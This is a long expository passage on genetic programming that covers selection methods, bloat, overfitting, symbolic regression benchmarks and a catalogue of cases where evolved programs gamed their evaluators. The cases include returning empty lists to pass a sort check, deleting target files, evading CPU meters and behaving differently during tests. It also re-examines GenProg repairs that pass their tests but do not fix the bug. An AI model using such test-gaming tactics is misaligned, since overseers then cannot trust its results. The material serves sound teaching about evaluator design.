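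Lexicase may not account for all of the gains, however. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (Geiger, Briesch and colleagues, 2025) compared epsilon-lexicase with tournaments on symbolic regression. When both methods used all the cases, tournaments did significantly worse on two of the three synthetic problems. When both used down-sampling, with a random tenth of the cases in each generation, they performed about equally, and tournaments took around 40% less time. Geiger and colleagues add that lexicase still seems to be ahead in program synthesis when both methods use down-sampling. A likely reason is that a formula with a small error is still useful, whereas a program that fails one test in ten usually isn't.

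A random subset can leave out an important case for several generations. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) describes an alternative, informed down-sampling, which uses the population's results to choose cases that differ from one another. The method significantly raised success rates in earlier PushGP experiments.

### Why programs grow

None of the scores so far depends on a program's size, yet programs in a long run usually grow. Poli and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which the average size stays level for a number of generations and then climbs quickly while the scores hardly improve. Some growth can be useful, because a run starts with small random trees and may need larger ones to handle every case. But bloat, which is growth with little improvement in score, slows down every later evaluation and leaves the designer with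 a program that is hard to read.

There are three main explanations, and in 2008 Poli and colleagues wrote that no single theory had won general acceptance.

One is that useless code protects a program from crossover. The tree 1 + (x × x) has five nodes, and a swap at almost any of them changes its output. Adding 0 × S, where S is any subtree of 92 nodes, gives a tree with 100 nodes and exactly the same score. If crossover picks nodes evenly, 92% of the cuts fall inside S, where they don't affect the score, so the larger tree is much more likely to have children as good as itself. A related idea is that useless code tends to sit near the bottom of a tree, in small subtrees. Crossover that replaces one of these removes little and inserts a subtree of average size, so children that keep their parent's score tend to be larger than the parent.

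McPhee and colleagues counted many crossovers that had no effect, which shows that there is plenty of useless code for this to work on. Simulations also support the idea. One model described by Poli and colleagues replaces the trees with just a fitness value and the lengths of the useful and useless code, and it produces effects very similar to those in real runs. They warn that such models leave out so much that it is hard to know which of their effects carry over to real runs.

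Another explanation is that there are more long programs than short ones, as the tree counts for the toy task showed. Beyond a certain size, the share of trees that compute any particular function settles at a constant, so the number of trees with a given score grows along with the total. A search that accepts any program as good as the ones it has will therefore mostly find longer ones. Researchers have measured this constant share for all 256 true-or-false functions of three inputs, and proved it for tree programs whose operations only return values and for machine code without loops. But these results describe the space of all programs, and don't show whether an evolving population drifts through that space or how fast.

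The most recent of the three explanations in the book concerns the sizes of the trees that crossover creates. On average, crossover inserts as much as it removes, so it has no effect on the average size by itself. Poli and McPhee put this into an equation for the expected average size in the next generation:

E[μ(t + 1)] = Σ ℓ × p(ℓ, t)

Here μ is the average size, and p(ℓ, t) is the probability of selecting a parent of size ℓ in generation t. Crossover does not appear in the equation, so the average can change only if selection favors some sizes over others. Crossover still spreads the sizes out, producing many very small trees.

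Suppose every tree in the population has the shape of 1 + (x × x), with five nodes. Its subtrees have 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1 nodes. If crossover picks nodes evenly, there are 25 equally likely swaps:

| Size of child | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of swaps | 3 | 4 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

The average size is still 5. But a single leaf scores very poorly on nearly any real task, so selection discards the one-node children, and the average size of the rest is 5.5. This repeats in the next generation, and the trees keep growing even though large trees have no advantage over medium ones.

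The equation is exact for a run that uses only this kind of crossover, so any other explanation has to be consistent with it. Other explanations can still be right. Protection from crossover, for example, is one reason selection might come to prefer large trees. Experiments by Geiger and colleagues also point to selection. All their set-ups used the same crossover at the same rate, but on the synthetic problems the median tree grew up to four times as large under plain tournaments as under epsilon-lexicase. Down-sampling removed most of the difference.

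### Keeping programs small

The simplest control is a limit on depth, such as the 17 levels in the set-ups described earlier. This limit is loose, because a tree of depth 17 can have 262,143 nodes if every function takes two arguments.

Size limits also affect which trees survive. When a child is too large, many systems copy its parent into the next generation instead. Parents close to the limit have the most oversized children, so they get copied most often, and the population fills up with trees that only just fit. Poli and colleagues suggest giving an oversized child the worst possible score, or discarding it and trying again. They also report that a depth limit leads to bushy trees in which most branches reach the limit, while a node limit leads to long, stringy ones.

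A size penalty, also called parsimony pressure, makes smallness part of the score. In the toy task, where a low score is good, the designer could add c points to the error for each node. The result depends heavily on c:

| Program | Nodes | Error | Score if c = 0.1 | Score if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + ((x + 1) × x) | 7 | 0 | 0.7 | 14.0 |
| x + 1 | 3 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 13.0 |

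When c is 2, the correct formula ranks last and a lone constant ranks first. The designer wanted the shorter of two good programs, but this score rewards shortness equally whether or not the program works. Poli and colleagues report that in real runs, the trees still bloat if the penalty is too low, and the population converges on tiny, useless programs if it is too high. The right value differs from problem to problem.

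Poli and McPhee found a way to calculate c afresh in each generation. Suppose that a high fitness f is good and that each program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to it. The expected change in average size is then Cov(ℓ, f), the covariance of size and fitness, divided by the average fitness. If the designer replaces f with f − cℓ, the covariance becomes Cov(ℓ, f) − c × Var(ℓ), where Var(ℓ) is the variance of the sizes. This is zero when

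c = Cov(ℓ, f) ÷ Var(ℓ)

so the penalty cancels whatever advantage large programs have at that moment. In their experiments it held the average size close to its starting value, apart from some drift. A cruder method gives a fitness of zero to some of the larger-than-average programs, chosen at random. The system doesn't have to run those programs at all, which saves time.

Two-objective selection compares programs on error and size separately, so it does not need a penalty weight for size. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. No program in the table above dominates another, so all three survive. The five-node tree (x + 1) − 0 would not survive, because x + 1 has the same error and fewer nodes.

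Trivial programs are a problem here too. No program is smaller than a single leaf, so none can dominate the leaf with the lowest error, and a population can collapse into single-node trees. Researchers have countered this by rewarding variety, increasing mutation, and sparing programs that are only slightly larger than a rival and no less fit. Designers can also wait until a run has found a good program, then add size as a second objective and let evolution trim the program.

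### Measuring overfitting

A program's size does not determine whether it is reliable. The formula x² + x + 1 + 0 × S is correct for every x, however large the subtree S is. To find out whether a program has overfitted, the designer needs a held-out test, a set of cases kept out of the search.

For most of their exercises, Helmuth and Spector recommend 100 to 200 training cases and ten times as many test cases. The test set needs to be this large because a program that is rarely wrong can pass all the training cases by luck. A program that gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs has a 61% chance of passing 50 random training cases and a 13% chance of passing 200, but only about a two in a billion chance of passing 2,000 test cases. If it is wrong on only one input in 1,000, it has an 82% chance of passing 200 training cases and a 14% chance of passing 2,000 test cases. These figures are for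 one program chosen in advance, and a search that tries thousands of programs has many more chances to find one that passes by luck. Random cases are also unlikely to include unusual inputs such as an empty string, so the benchmarks add hand-picked cases.

When Hernandez and colleagues cut the number of training cases from 200 to 50, PushGP solved 14 tasks instead of 17. Successes fell from 19 runs in 100 to 6 on a task called Find Pair, and from 82 to 66 on Fizz Buzz. They rose on some other tasks, including Square Digits, where they went from none to 15. The researchers counted only programs that passed both sets, so the results don't separate runs that overfitted from runs that never fitted the training cases.

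For formulas, Geiger and colleagues subtract the training error from the test error and treat a large difference as a sign of overfitting. On a problem with only five relevant inputs, the difference was about the same for every selection method. When they added irrelevant inputs, for a total of up to 50, it became clearly smaller with down-sampling than without. On real data, the methods differed little on datasets with five or six inputs, but down-sampling helped on those with 15 and 124. This makes sense, because evolution can't fit a formula to the chance features of a few data points if the points keep changing.

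But the measure understates overfitting on their noisy synthetic problems, because they added noise only to the training data. The true formula would therefore have a larger error on the training data than on the test data.

### Simplifying the winner

One remedy for overfitting is to simplify the program after the run. The computer deletes a random piece, scores the program again on the training cases, and keeps the deletion if no error has changed. It repeats this many times. Deleting pieces can help because it may change how the program behaves on inputs outside the training cases. Simplifying the algebra would not help, since an equivalent formula makes the same mistakes.

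Suppose the winner in the toy task is x² + x + 1 + (x − x) % (x − 3). Under protected division, the last term is 1 when x is 3 and 0 everywhere else. None of the 21 data points is at x = 3, so deleting the term doesn't change any training error, and it makes the formula correct at x = 3 too.

This is not guaranteed. If the term had been right at x = 3 and the rest of the formula wrong, the same procedure would still have deleted the term. The method assumes that code with no effect on the training cases is more likely to be an accident than a solution to cases the search never tried.

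Other systems simplify expressions during the search. Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, developed a method that stores the expressions it has evaluated and groups those with nearly the same outputs, so it can replace a large expression with a smaller one from the same group. Aldeia reports that the resulting formulas were simpler and more accurate.

### How well symbolic regression performs

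Symbolic regression is one of the oldest uses of genetic programming, which now competes with many other methods at this task. *SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods on 50 tasks with known formulas, selected from a pool of 664. Each method had three runs per task, with up to three hours per run. The table shows the results for the four methods the paper classes as evolutionary and, for comparison, three others. All scores are out of 100.

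| Method | How it searches | Fit within the training range | Fit outside that range | Resemblance to the true formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | Evolution | 70 | 66 | 45 |
| SymbolFit | Evolution | 59 | 48 | 30 |
| PyOperon | Evolution | 39 | 31 | 25 |
| gplearn | Evolution | 31 | 25 | 28 |
| iMCTS | Tree search | 78 | 73 | 42 |
| FePySR | Hybrid with a neural network | 60 | 55 | 48 |
| LLM-SR | Language model | 43 | 33 | 36 |

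The scores for fit are logarithmic, with about seven points for each tenfold change in error. Always guessing the average would score around 14. PySR's lead of 39 points over gplearn therefore means its error is more than 100,000 times smaller on a typical task, although outputs that could not be evaluated score zero, which may account for part of the gap. The best and worst evolutionary systems are further apart than PySR and the overall leader, iMCTS, so knowing that a system uses genetic programming is little help in predicting how well it will do. Zhang and colleagues mostly used default settings, and they note that tuning could change the order.

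The score in the last column includes partial credit. A formula earns full marks if the language model Opus 5 judges it equivalent to the true one, and otherwise up to half marks for having a similar structure, the right variables and the right operations. The score is therefore an upper limit on how often a method found the true formula. FePySR scored highest, and it found the true formula in at most 48% of its runs. iMCTS, which fits the data best, ranks fourth on this score.

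Methods also often fit the data well with the wrong formula on SRBench, an older benchmark. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* describes a large group of methods that fit the test data almost perfectly but with long formulas, most of which only approximate the true ones.

SRBench counts a formula as recovered only if it matches the true one exactly, apart from an added or multiplied constant. This can be harsh. One task is to recover the electric potential of a dipole, p cos θ ÷ (4πε₀r²), with ε₀ treated as another variable. The paper's systematic search returned p cos θ ÷ (10.44 ε₀^1.5 r²), which has the right dependence on p, θ and r but the wrong power of ε₀, so SRBench scores it as a failure. The paper therefore adds its own measure, the share of subexpressions that the two formulas have in common, which is 0.47 for this answer.

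## Recognising an exploit: the documented cases

In the toy task, 1 ÷ (x − x) gets a perfect score only under a badly chosen scoring rule. Researchers have run into the same problem in real searches for decades. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected most of the well-known cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). They asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, and the researchers whose stories they chose became co-authors.

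The collection covers every kind of evolutionary search on a computer, so only some of the cases are genetic programming. In others, the candidates were neural networks (simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths determine the output), the bodies of simulated creatures, or designs such as lenses. The table sorts the main cases by the gap in the evaluator that made them possible.

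| Gap in the evaluator | Case | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete check | Sorting program that returns nothing | Program |
| Evaluator open to the candidate | Deleted target files | Program |
| | Tic-tac-toe opponents that crash | Neural network |
| Wrong meter | Programs that sleep forever | Program |
| Faulty simulator | Aircraft brake | Program |
| | Carbon atoms on one point | Design |
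| | Twitching swimmers | Body and its controller |
| Literal measure | Falling towers, somersaulting "jumpers" | Body and its controller |
| | Lens 20 metres thick | Design |
| Predictable inputs | Food and poison in alternation | Neural network |
| | Organisms that stop replicating during a test | Program |

### Incomplete checks

GenProg is a genetic programming system that repairs software by copying, deleting and reordering its code, and scores each version by the tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked that the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list (Weimer, 2013, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*).

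The check amounted to this:

```
check(output):
    for each pair of neighbours a, b in output:
        if a > b: return "fail"
    return "pass"
```

An empty list has no neighbours, so the loop never runs and the check returns "pass". A sorted list must be in order, but it must also contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times:

```
check(input, output):
    for each pair of neighbours a, b in output:
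        if a > b: return "fail"
    for each value v in input or output:
        if count(v, input) ≠ count(v, output): return "fail"
    return "pass"
```

Weaker corrections leave smaller gaps. Suppose the input is [3, 1, 3]:

| Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same length, same set of values | In order, same count of each value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | pass | fail | fail | fail |
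| [0, 0, 0] | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| [1, 1, 3] | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| [1, 3, 3] | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Weimer says that more tests led to a better repair. Those tests must have checked for something different, because an empty list passes the original check on every input. Held-out tests that applied the same check to new lists would therefore have missed the problem, though anyone who looked at the output would have seen it.

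In another early trial, GenProg had to repair a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST, the command that browsers use to send data. The five tests of normal behaviour covered tasks such as fetching a page. GenProg closed the hole by removing POST. When the team added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) look back on GenProg in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*. They point out that tests specify only part of what a program should do, so one can always construct a program that passes them and fails at the rest. Some gaps are easy to find in advance, though. Weimer suggests asking whether a test could be passed by an empty program, one that always crashes, or one that loops forever. For example, a test that only checks whether a program finishes within ten seconds would pass the first two.

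### Evaluators that a candidate can change

Another GenProg experiment compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores. The researchers read the programs and found that they were still broken. One had deleted the text files when it ran, and without them the scoring code gave full marks to that program and all the others.

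A script like this would behave that way:

```
error = 0
for each target file that exists:
    error = error + difference(output, target)
```

With no target files, the loop never runs and every error is zero. The sorting check has the same flaw, since it also counts faults and an empty list has none. But the program that returned an empty list raised only its own score, while the one that deleted the target files raised every program's score. From then on, working and broken programs scored the same, so selection could not favour the working ones, and the program that deleted the files had no advantage over the rest.

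Lehman and colleagues cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) for this case. That paper does not mention the deletion, but Weimer does in a 2013 talk. The paper says the team ran candidates in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, because a randomly changed program might do anything. This protects the real computer, but not target files inside the virtual machine with the candidate.

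The evaluator also includes any opponents a candidate plays against. In 1997, students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could select squares extremely far away. Networks that opened with a distant move won many games, because the opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed. At one byte per square, storing a grid that reaches a million squares across and a million up takes a terabyte. Storing only the occupied squares would have prevented these crashes.

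Some of GenProg's candidates did damage without any sign that it helped their scores. Weimer lists programs that killed the shell that had started them, used up memory until Linux shut down GenProg, or emailed the developers so often that Amazon, whose servers they were using, suspected spam. Such damage is a reason to isolate candidates, but it is an exploit only if it raises a score.

### Meters that measure the wrong thing

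Evolved programs often contain infinite loops, so one GenProg project limited the processor time each program could use. The search then produced programs that slept forever. Sleeping uses almost no processor time, so these programs stayed within the limit even though they never finished.

The researchers cared about how long they had to wait, and elapsed time measures that directly. Schulte and colleagues stopped every test after eight seconds of elapsed time, which ends both sleeping and looping programs.

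GenProg also produced a repair of the programming language PHP that always crashed but passed the tests. When a program ends, Unix systems report a single number that combines the program's exit code, where zero means success, with the signal that killed it, if any. PHP's test code and GenProg's unpacked this number differently. A script that reads only the exit code of a crashed program gets zero and records a pass. Each piece of code could have been correct by its own conventions, and Weimer asks who would be at fault for such an error if a company were using the system.

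### Faulty simulators

In 1997, Robert Feldt used genetic programming to write control software for the equipment that brings aircraft to a halt when they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. A good program stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

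Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bugs in the evolutionary algorithm, then checked the simulator. The evolved programs were causing forces too large for the computer to store, and the stored value sometimes rolled over to zero. A 16-bit counter, for example, can hold numbers up to 65,535, so it stores 65,536 as 0. The simulator then recorded no force, and the program got a perfect score for a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft.

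Feldt (1998) later reported evolving 80 controllers for this system and testing them on 10,000 cases. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999), he proposed making use of this kind of surprise by running genetic programming at the start of a software project to find out which inputs are difficult and how demanding each requirement is.

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, similar to a buckyball, which is a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The search scored each candidate arrangement by the energy that the physicists' model calculated. They had checked this model carefully, but the search found an arrangement with very low energy in which all the atoms occupied the same point. The physicists changed the model to rule this out and ran the search again. The new best-scoring arrangement broke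 a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration. A model can be accurate for all the arrangements physicists normally study but wrong about those nobody would think to try.

In 1994, Karl Sims created virtual creatures whose bodies, made of connected blocks, evolved together with the networks of calculating units that controlled their joints. When he scored the creatures on swimming speed, some moved impossibly fast by twitching small body parts.

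The cause was Euler's method, which the simulator first used to calculate motion. It moves time forward in steps of length h and treats speed and force as constant within each step. For a weight on a spring, this adds energy at every step, multiplying the total by

1 + (hω)²

where ω is 2π divided by the time the weight takes to bounce up and down once. If a bounce takes 628 steps, the energy grows by about 11% over 1,000 steps. If it takes 63 steps, the energy grows about 20,000-fold. Swimming bodies are more complicated than springs, but this shows why a simulator that is accurate for ordinary movements can give energy away to anything that moves fast enough. Sims's published simulator used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the step to suit.

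Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different bug. If two corners of a creature's own body touched in a certain way, the collision code threw it into the air.

Nearly 20 years later, Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. A robot's design therefore controlled how accurately it was tested. The search produced robots with only a few cells, which sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them back out, giving them energy they had not generated, so they vibrated across the floor. The researchers prevented this by raising the minimum size, adding damping on contact with the ground and changing how the simulator set its time steps.

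Commercial games make imperfect simulators too. The developers of NERO, a game that evolved its robots' behaviour during play, found that the robots could wiggle up vertical walls because of an obscure bug in the game engine. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved neural networks to play the Atari game Q*bert, using the game's score as fitness. One network finished the first level with a particular sequence of moves, after which the platforms blinked and the game kept adding points instead of going on to the next level. The network scored nearly a million, compared with a previous best of about 24,000 among comparable systems.

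### Measures taken literally

Sometimes the simulator works but the designer has defined the goal badly. To evolve walking, Sims scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A tower 20 metres tall that topples from a fixed base moves its centre about 10 metres sideways, which averages one metre per second without any muscles. Some creatures added a somersault to get further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse and settle before scoring began, so that the initial fall no longer counted.

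Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jumped. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few produced tall towers that stood still. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest, which a motionless tower can't raise. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw long poles with a heavy "head" at the top. Each one kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot up into the air as the pole turned over.

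A definition that Sims had used in 1994 avoids both problems. The score is the greatest height reached by whichever part of the creature is lowest at each moment. The table gives rough scores in centimetres under all three definitions for a real jumper like those in Krcah's first experiment, and for a made-up tower and pole, each 70 centimetres tall.

| Creature | Highest point of the centre of gravity | Highest point of the block that started lowest | Greatest height of the lowest part |
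|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| Motionless tower | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Somersaulting pole | 70 | 70 | close to 0 |

The second and third definitions sound almost the same and differ only when a creature turns over, which the second rewards. Even the third depends on a correct simulator, because the corner-collision bug throws the whole creature into the air.

Evolved designs can meet a written specification just as literally. Gagné and colleagues evolved a system of lenses that was twice as good as two earlier solutions, which another search method had identified as probably optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick because no requirement limited the thickness. Marc Schoenauer's team tried to work out the arrangement of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored each candidate by a standard criterion in geology.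 The scores were very high, but the winning layouts were chaotic piles of angular rock, and an expert said that nobody with any experience of such data could accept them.

Lehman and colleagues attribute these results to knowledge that experts don't write down. An optical designer would not think to forbid a 20-metre lens, because no colleague would propose one.

### Predictable inputs

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune studied how neural networks can learn something new without forgetting what they already know. Their simulated agents had to learn which of a series of objects were food and which were poison. The researchers reassigned the labels at random in every generation, so that agents would have to learn the answers during their lives rather than inherit them.

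Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. When the researchers examined these networks, they realised that they had always alternated food and poison. An agent that had just eaten food could skip the next object and eat the one after, without checking either. Putting the objects in random order removed the exploit, since alternating would then be right only about half the time.

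Charles Ofria's case is harder to classify because his experiment had no fitness function. His organisms were small programs that copied themselves and competed for space. Those that performed certain calculations ran faster, and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations, so he had to stop them from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how quickly the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

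The organisms' copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they received those inputs, so the test recorded them as harmless. They went back to copying quickly in the main environment.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. Speeds still rose, but less than before. Some organisms now performed the speed-up calculations only some of the time. If an organism performs one with probability p, the chance that it does not do so in the test but does afterwards is p × (1 − p), which peaks at one in four when p = ½. He finally solved the problem by tracking how fast each line of organisms copied itself in the main environment, instead of relying on a separate test, and removing any that outpaced its ancestors.

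In the food experiment, the pattern was always present, so an agent did not need to tell when it was being tested. Ofria's first group of organisms behaved differently in the test than elsewhere, so measuring them more carefully in the same test would only have reinforced the wrong conclusion.

### What gave the exploits away

A suspicious score was often the first sign of an exploit. In the deleted-files case, many programs suddenly got perfect scores. Feldt's landings were almost perfect from the start, and Krcah's jumpers improved nearly tenfold. Ofria noticed a rise in a quantity that he had designed the experiment to hold constant. In the food experiment, the networks seemed too simple for what they did. To find out what had happened, someone had to read the code, watch the creature move or trace the calculation.

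A suspected exploit can also turn out to be a correct solution. Babak Hodjat tested a system on the multiplexer and got solutions with fewer rules than his team thought the problem required. The team expected to find a bug in the fitness calculation, so they ran the solutions on every possible input, and every output was correct. Fewer rules were enough because the system applied them in a fixed order, so later rules didn't need to check for cases that earlier ones had already handled.

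Whether a strange result is an exploit depends on what the designer wanted. One team evolved many different ways for a six-legged robot to walk, so that it could switch to another if a leg broke. They looked for a gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, including one where no foot ever did, which they thought was impossible. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This is as odd as Krcah's somersaulting poles, but Lehman and colleagues count it as a valid solution, and it would be useful to a robot with damaged feet.

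Other strange results are overfitting. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations it did this perfectly. But it worked only at the temperature of the lab and depended on quirks of that particular chip. The circuit did the task under the conditions Thompson used to score it, and testing it on a second chip or in a warmer room would have exposed the weakness.

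### How much the cases prove

Lehman and colleagues received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. Many of the 32 are unexpected valid solutions or parallels with biology rather than exploits. The collection shows that exploits occur in many kinds of evolutionary search, but it can't show how often, because nobody knows how many experiments the contributors ran without incident.

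Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, say that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected is probably the most common surprise in the field. They base this judgement on experience and suggest a survey to measure how often surprises occur. Researchers tend to remember and submit their most striking stories, which makes exploits look more common or more dramatic than they are. But journal articles usually describe only the final, successful experiment, so many exploits never appear in print. In software repair, researchers have counted bad results, though not exploits as such. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, found that the overwhelming majority of the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems were incorrect.

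The stories are better supported than most anecdotes because the people who ran the experiments helped to write them up. Some were also recorded earlier. Weimer described the empty list, the deleted file and the sleeping programs in his 2013 talk, and *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) includes film of creatures that found unexpected ways to cheat.

Lehman and colleagues ask readers to trust the experimenters' own reports that the results surprised them. A sceptic could object that these are ordinary bugs that a careful programmer would have foreseen, since every programmer knows that a sorted list should contain the original items. Lehman and colleagues reply that this is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable something was once we know it happened.

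That reply defends the researchers, but it doesn't answer the first half of the objection. The gaps were mostly ordinary bugs, but they did an unusual amount of damage. A sorting test that accepts an empty list may do no harm for years if people write the programs, because nobody trying to sort a list would return nothing. A search has no such intention, and a program that returns an empty list is often easier to reach than a correct one.

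Other cases are better evidence that care is not enough. Krcah, Ofria and the carbon physicists each saw an exploit, fixed the gap it used, and then met another exploit in the next run that they had not foreseen. People had been playing Q*bert for decades when a network found a bug that gave it endless points, and even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

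## Checking evolved software repairs that pass their tests

Researchers have published thousands of machine-made software repairs, and others have checked them, so it is possible to count how often a repaired program passes its tests but fails to do its job. The first large set came from GenProg, the system that produced the empty list and the deleted target files.

### How GenProg repairs a program

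GenProg starts from an existing program with a bug, so it doesn't have to build anything from random parts. It needs some tests that the program already passes, which represent behaviour to keep, and at least one that fails because of the bug. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2009), in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, illustrate the method with a program for the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

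```
gcd(a, b):
    if a == 0:
        print b
    while b != 0:
        if a > b: a = a - b
        else:     b = b - a
    print a
    exit
```

For a = 0 and b = 55, the program prints the right answer, 55, and then loops forever, because subtracting zero from b leaves b unchanged. The failing test is gcd(0, 55), which should print 55 and stop. The passing test is gcd(1071, 1029), which prints 21.

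GenProg first works out where to make changes, a step called fault localisation. It records which statements each test runs. A statement that only the failing test reaches gets a weight of 1, and one that passing tests also reach gets a small weight, such as 0.01. GenProg then picks statements to mutate according to these weights. Here only the failing test reaches "print b", so GenProg makes most of its changes there.

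A mutation deletes the statement, inserts another statement after it, or swaps it with another. GenProg copies statements from elsewhere in the same program instead of writing new ones, assuming that a program that lacks a check in one place probably has a similar check in another. In this example, copying "exit" to just after "print b" fixes the bug.

The fitness function is a weighted count of the tests passed. The tests that the original program already passes matter because there are easier ways to pass the failing test than fixing the bug. A program that only prints b and exits would pass gcd(0, 55), but it would print 1029 instead of 21 on the other test. Once a candidate passes every test, GenProg removes any edits that aren't needed to pass the tests and returns the rest as the repair.

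In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues extended the method to programs with millions of lines. They stored each candidate as a list of edits instead of a whole program. They also dropped the swap, which had been up to ten times less successful than the other edits, and instead replaced one statement with a copy of another. They now counted failing tests double. To save time, GenProg scored each candidate on the failing tests and a random tenth of the others, and ran the full set only on candidates that passed all of those.

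Le Goues and colleagues tried this version on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters. Each bug got ten parallel runs, with 40 candidates and at most ten generations per run. GenProg found a repair that passed all the tests for 55 of the bugs. The computing cost $403, or $7.32 per repaired bug. They compared two repairs with the human fixes in detail, but they had not read all the repairs and left a study of their quality to future work. They also expected developers to check any repair before using it.

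The score gave the search little guidance. Most of the bugs had only one failing test, so if the original program passed 100 other tests, it would score 100 and a full repair would score 102. A candidate that fixed the bug but broke three other tests would score 99, less than the original program. Qi and colleagues point out that a genetic search can easily become a random one under these conditions. RSRepair, a similar system that searches at random, reportedly found repairs faster than GenProg.

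### The 2015 re-examination

Qi and colleagues downloaded the published GenProg repairs, applied each one, and compared the program's output with the correct output on the original test inputs. They did the same for RSRepair and AE, a related system that doesn't use random search. Then they judged whether each repair that passed was correct.

| System | Repairs checked | Pass the tests when scored correctly | Right | Passing repairs that amount to one deletion |
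|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

So 304 of GenProg's 414 repairs failed at least one test that they had supposedly passed. The scripts that ran the tests were at fault. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program reported success and did not check the image. PHP had another problem besides the misread exit codes described earlier. Its test script was a PHP program, and GenProg ran it on the version of PHP it had just modified, so a candidate repair could interfere with its own test.

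The other 110 repairs did pass their tests, but only five were correct, and those five fixed just two of the 105 bugs. The remaining 105 repairs had overfitted to those tests, and Qi and colleagues wrote new tests that showed they were wrong.

Nearly all the passing repairs had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or adding one early return or exit. This often happened when only the failing test used a particular feature, so GenProg could remove the feature and make that test pass without causing any other test to fail. In libtiff, for example, a faulty safety check was rejecting valid input. The repairs removed the check, which reopened a known security hole that let an attacker run code remotely.

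Deleting code is sometimes the correct fix. One Python bug concerned whether the year "70" meant 1970. The developers fixed it by removing 17 lines and the table those lines used, and GenProg removed the same 17 lines. In GenProg's defence, Qi and colleagues found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the program did, so there was no bug to fix. They understood that libtiff's developers, not GenProg's, had written the weak libtiff scripts.

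Next, Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added their new tests, and reran GenProg wherever it had produced a wrong repair. It found 13 new repairs, all wrong, for two of the bugs. They added tests to catch those and ran it again, and it found no repairs.

Better tests had led to a good repair in GenProg's early web-server trial, but here they only stopped the bad ones. One likely reason is that GenProg's edits could not produce the right repairs. A later system called SPR could make a wider range of edits, and its possible candidates included correct repairs for 20 of the 105 bugs. GenProg's edits could have produced only three of those 20.

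### Kali, which can only remove things

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair system that can't add new behaviour. Its only edits are forcing an "if" to always go the same way, inserting an early return, and deleting a statement. It ranks statements by how likely they are to be involved in the bug, takes the top 500, and tries its edits on them in a fixed order, without any evolution, until one passes all the tests. This came to fewer than 1,700 candidates for every bug where it found a repair, and the search usually took tens of minutes.

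| System | Bugs attempted | Bugs with a passing repair | Bugs with a right repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 |

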